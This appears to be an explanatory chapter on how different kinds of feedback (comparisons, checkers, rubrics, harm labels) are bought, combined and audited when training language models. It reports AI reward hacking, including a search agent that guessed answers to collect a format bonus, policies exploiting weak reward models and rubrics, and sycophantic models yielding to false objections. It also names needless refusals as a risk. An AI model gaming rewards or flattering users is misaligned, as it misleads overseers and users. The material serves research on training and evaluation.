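| Price or rating | How much better, or how good | Annotators | Low | People use scales differently | Unnoticed errors cost nothing |
| Checker's verdict | Whether an answer passes a test | Programmers | High to build, then low | Rejects unusual correct answers | The policy exploits gaps in the test |
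| Fact check or settled forecast | Truth, and whether confidence is justified | Experts, search models, later events | Medium to high | Missing or outdated evidence | The policy says too little, or repeats errors in the key |
| Clicks, edits, later ratings | How users react | Users | Very low, higher for later ratings | Few users respond | Flattery and manipulation |
| Harm label | Who gets hurt, and how badly | Affected people, specialists | High | Guesses about consequences | Needless refusals and omissions |
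| Several votes per item | How far people differ | A panel from chosen groups | Several comparisons | Too few votes per item | The policy still follows the majority |
| Comment, correction or step mark | What went wrong, and where | Experts, strong models | About three comparisons for a comment | Critics blame sound work | The model copies the critic's mistakes |
| Rubric or principle | The standard itself | Experts, the public | High to write, low to apply | Graders misread criteria | The policy satisfies only the list |
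| Worked example | What good conduct looks like | Skilled writers, strong models | Medium to high | Writers' personal habits | The model copies the surface |

### What the same money buys

If a program can check the property, the developer should use it first, because each further check costs almost nothing. Otherwise, suppose the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. The same money could instead buy 2,000 pairs judged by five people each, or about 9,260 comparisons with a stated price, since stating a price makes each label take about 8% longer. The table uses the noise level estimated earlier, at which one person picks the better answer 84% of the time.

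| Purchase | Pairs | Reliability of each label | Total information about which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per pair | 10,000 | 84% | 3,600 bits |
| One priced comparison per pair | 9,260 | 84% | 3,400 bits |
| Five people per pair | 2,000 | 97% | 1,700 bits |

Collecting prices leaves the developer with about 270 fewer bits of information about which answer is better, but each price has to supply only 0.03 bits of useful information about the strength of the preference to make up for that. Priced comparisons are therefore the better choice for a general assistant, where training may improve jokes while making medical answers worse. The developer can leave the prices out if every prompt matters about equally, as in a tool that only summarises news.

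Collecting five votes on one pair provides less than half as much information about which answer is better as collecting one vote on each of five pairs, because later votes mostly repeat earlier ones. Five votes per pair are still better for a test set, where wrong labels can hide a real improvement. They also suit contested subjects, where the developer wants to know how often people disagree. The 97% figure assumes that the five people don't share a bias, such as a preference for a warm tone.

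None of these purchases is good for finding small factual errors. One expert check is about as useful as fifty votes for that task, so most projects need a mixture. If an expert check costs as much as ten votes, a developer could spend a tenth of the money on 100 expert checks, another tenth on 200 pairs judged by five people each, and the rest on about 7,400 priced comparisons. The developer should keep the expert checks and the five-person pairs out of training and use them as tests.

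Buying comparisons in batches also makes sense. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open language model, reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference training for different kinds of task. It also reports that using better models to write the answers brought no improvement at first, and that the gains came from pairs in which one answer was clearly better than the other.

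### Sums, gates and separate scores

The simplest way to combine labels is a weighted sum. For example, a letter could earn *w* points for the correct date and up to 10 for its tone. A gate instead scores every letter with the wrong date zero and scores the others on tone alone.

| Letter | Date | Tone | Sum, *w* = 5 | Sum, *w* = 12 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Wrong | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
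| Stiff | Correct | 3 | 8 | 15 | 3 |

With a weight of 5 on the date, the warm letter scores higher despite its false statement, because its tone outweighs the error. To prevent this, the weight on the date has to exceed 10, the most that tone can add. If the developer later adds another quality worth up to 10 points, the weight has to exceed 20.

A gate prevents such trades no matter how many qualities the developer adds, but like any pass-or-fail test, it gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer fails. Checker errors also accumulate. If five gates each independently reject 10% of sound answers, together they reject 41%.

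A developer who trains a separate model for each property, as in the constrained method described earlier, can decide later how to balance the properties. The developer can see which score changed and adjust the balance without collecting new labels, but has to train more models.

Gates work best for requirements that a developer would never trade off and can check reliably. Sums suit qualities that people trade off against each other, such as brevity and detail. Separate scores make sense when different people have to judge the properties, or when people still disagree about the right balance.

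Recent pipelines control side rewards with gates, which are conditions an answer must meet to earn a reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, gives a bonus for short answers only if their quality is high enough. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that their search agent at Amazon received an ungated bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn any reward. An agent can still make two pointless calls and answer from memory, so they check its records for this.

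For instruction-following, Chang and colleagues reward an answer only if it meets every required criterion. They leave out merely desirable criteria. When they included them, with about ten criteria per prompt, the policy produced long, repetitive answers aimed at meeting as many criteria as possible.

Chang and colleagues also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the spread of rewards when training their search agent, because the division lets a trivial difference in partial credit count as much as a real solution. In a paired test, the agent's held-out scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it, and the version without it scored higher at every matching evaluation.

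### Experiments with several kinds of feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three ways to learn from several kinds of feedback. A developer can convert them all to one format, treat every label as evidence about one hidden reward, or use each kind for a different purpose.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, most of them involving walking robots or driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description stated the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and the behaviour of expert agents. For each kind, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 labels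 and then used it to train an agent.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions also lost less accuracy than those trained on ratings and comparisons.

This experiment is good evidence that comparisons have no inherent advantage, but it doesn't establish that descriptions are the best use of a labeling budget. Each description applied to a single moment, while each rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps, so 10,000 labels of each kind did not contain the same information. People would also find it hard to state the average value of a cluster of robot movements. The experiment did not involve language models or human annotators.

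Metz and colleagues then averaged the six reward models. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but no better than a typical kind, and sometimes worse, in a walking task. Averaging can fail because separately trained models score on different scales, so the model with the largest numbers has the most influence.

A follow-up paper, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), fitted one reward function to all the feedback at once, using a method that builds on Jeon and colleagues' model of feedback. The simulated feedback consisted of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor halts an agent that is doing badly. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

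| Task | Average of separate reward models | One reward function fitted to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with rare rewards | 94 | 100 |
| Grid with a cliff | 55 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 47 | 95 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 60 | 94 |

Adding more kinds of label did not always help. Demonstrations alone scored 116 on the landing task. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of labels fixed, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks, but one informative kind often beat mixtures in the grid tasks. A developer with little money should therefore avoid spreading it over many kinds of label.

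Combining types of feedback protected against some kinds of bad data. In the grid tasks, the combined method kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they corrupted the demonstrations. Real annotators may share biases across all their labels, which this simulation didn't test. Still, the result is a reason to check demonstrations, such as example answers, especially carefully.

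### How open pipelines divide the work

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that training on tasks that a program can check or a rubric can grade is now standard. Chang and colleagues document a complete pipeline built without buying new human labels. The model first learns to imitate 9 million public examples, then goes through seven stages of reinforcement learning.

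| Stage | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and puzzles | Programs compare answers with a key or test them |
| Programming | Programs run tests |
| Instruction-following | Programs and an AI judge check required criteria |
| General tool use | A program inspects the final state of a simulated service |
| Software work | Programs run tests |
| Web search | An AI judge compares the answer with a key |
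| Open-ended answers | A Bradley-Terry reward model scores the answer |

The order of the training stages depends mainly on how easily a policy could game each reward. The preference-based reward comes last, so the policy has the least time to exploit it. This reward is used to make answers concise, helpful and harmless where no checker exists. This stage raised the model's win rate from 83% to 89% on difficult prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, where another company's finished version of the same base model achieved 60%.

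The reward model also couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met complicated instructions, so Chang and colleagues left prompts with such instructions out of the last stage. Training on prompts from HelpSteer3 made scientific reasoning and instruction-following worse.

NVIDIA divides the work among several models as well as into stages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a general model, first trained with verifiable rewards in many environments, and more than ten specialist teachers. The general model writes an answer, and the relevant teacher gives each token a score, called its advantage, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the general model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the general model gives it 0.3, the advantage is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69.

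Comparisons remain important for the chat teacher, whose reward model compares two answers, using written principles if the developer supplies them. NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaker reward models, so it built a new reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. The factual-accuracy teacher learned to abstain when uncertain, and was also trained on preference data to keep its answers from becoming narrow or unhelpful. On a test of avoiding false answers, the general model scored 5 after imitation, 46 after training with verifiable rewards and 79 after learning from the teachers.

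*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) keeps this use of preferences and adds newly collected preference data. It compares every answer with a fixed answer from another model and averages the scores for separate criteria. Training for Olmo 3 and the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) still includes a DPO stage between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Pairwise labels are now also used to train graders. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses them to train one model that writes criteria and another that applies those criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used pairwise rewards without human labels to improve creative writing, and people preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method also beat training with a separate rubric for each prompt.

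### Checking with a different kind of data

Testing a model on held-out labels of the same kind can show that it has learned the labels, but it won't reveal problems that those labels miss. The most useful test uses evidence that the training data lacked.

| Trained on | Test with |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Fact checks, and objections to correct answers |
| Checker verdicts | New hidden tests, and people who read the work |
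| Rubric scores | Blind comparisons by experts who haven't seen the rubric |
| User clicks | Later ratings from a random sample of users |
| Harm labels | Searches for needless refusals and missing information |
| Examples of good conduct | Tasks unlike the examples |

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows why such tests are needed. After models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, the researchers objected, for example by telling the model it was wrong and should admit its mistake. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after imitation training and 32% after DPO. Later training with verifiable rewards left the rate about the same.

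The DPO data taught the model to give in to false objections, although only 11 of its roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact and none showed a model giving in to a false objection. The behavior came from the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and DPO trained the new model to resemble the large one in this respect too. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced this to 0.6%.

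Blank and colleagues found that removing even 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. KTO, APO and other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. In October 2026, Anthropic likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

These results qualify Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training adds little sycophancy. In Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, DPO slightly lowered the rate of giving in. The effect depends on where the answers came from, so developers need to test their own models.

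Developers should also audit the labels. If experts overturn 15 of 100 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate probably lies between 9% and 23%. The reasons for the errors matter as much as the rate, because a model will learn a legal error that is repeated in fifteen letters, while scattered mistakes add noise.

Tests in unfamiliar situations can show whether a model has learned more than the training format. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Chang and colleagues evaluated their search agent with a search engine it had never used and a stronger judge than the one used in training. The agent still improved on all three search benchmarks.

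Measuring a reward model's accuracy is no substitute for testing the policy trained with it. In one of the walking tasks used by Metz and colleagues, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. In another, the match was weak, but some agents came close to expert performance.

During training, the developer should score a fixed set of prompts with both the training reward and an independent audit. If the reward keeps rising while the audit score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward, and the developer should go back to the last checkpoint where both improved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) found this divergence when an ordinary Bradley-Terry model selected answers that drifted further from the starting model. The paper tested its proposed remedy on benchmarks and in a blind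 comparison by people.

The audit should cover every important ability after each training stage. Training on software tasks raised the Rufus-Air model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again. Chang and colleagues didn't run that test between the last two stages, so they can't say which one erased the gain.

Such effects are easier to trace when each dataset has its own training run. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes five adapters (small sets of added weights), each trained on a separate dataset and compared with the original model on the same tasks. An adapter trained only on questions about PDF documents scored 8 points higher than the original model on a test of office automation, partly because it read the spreadsheets more often. If the score had fallen, the developer would have known which dataset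 to remove.
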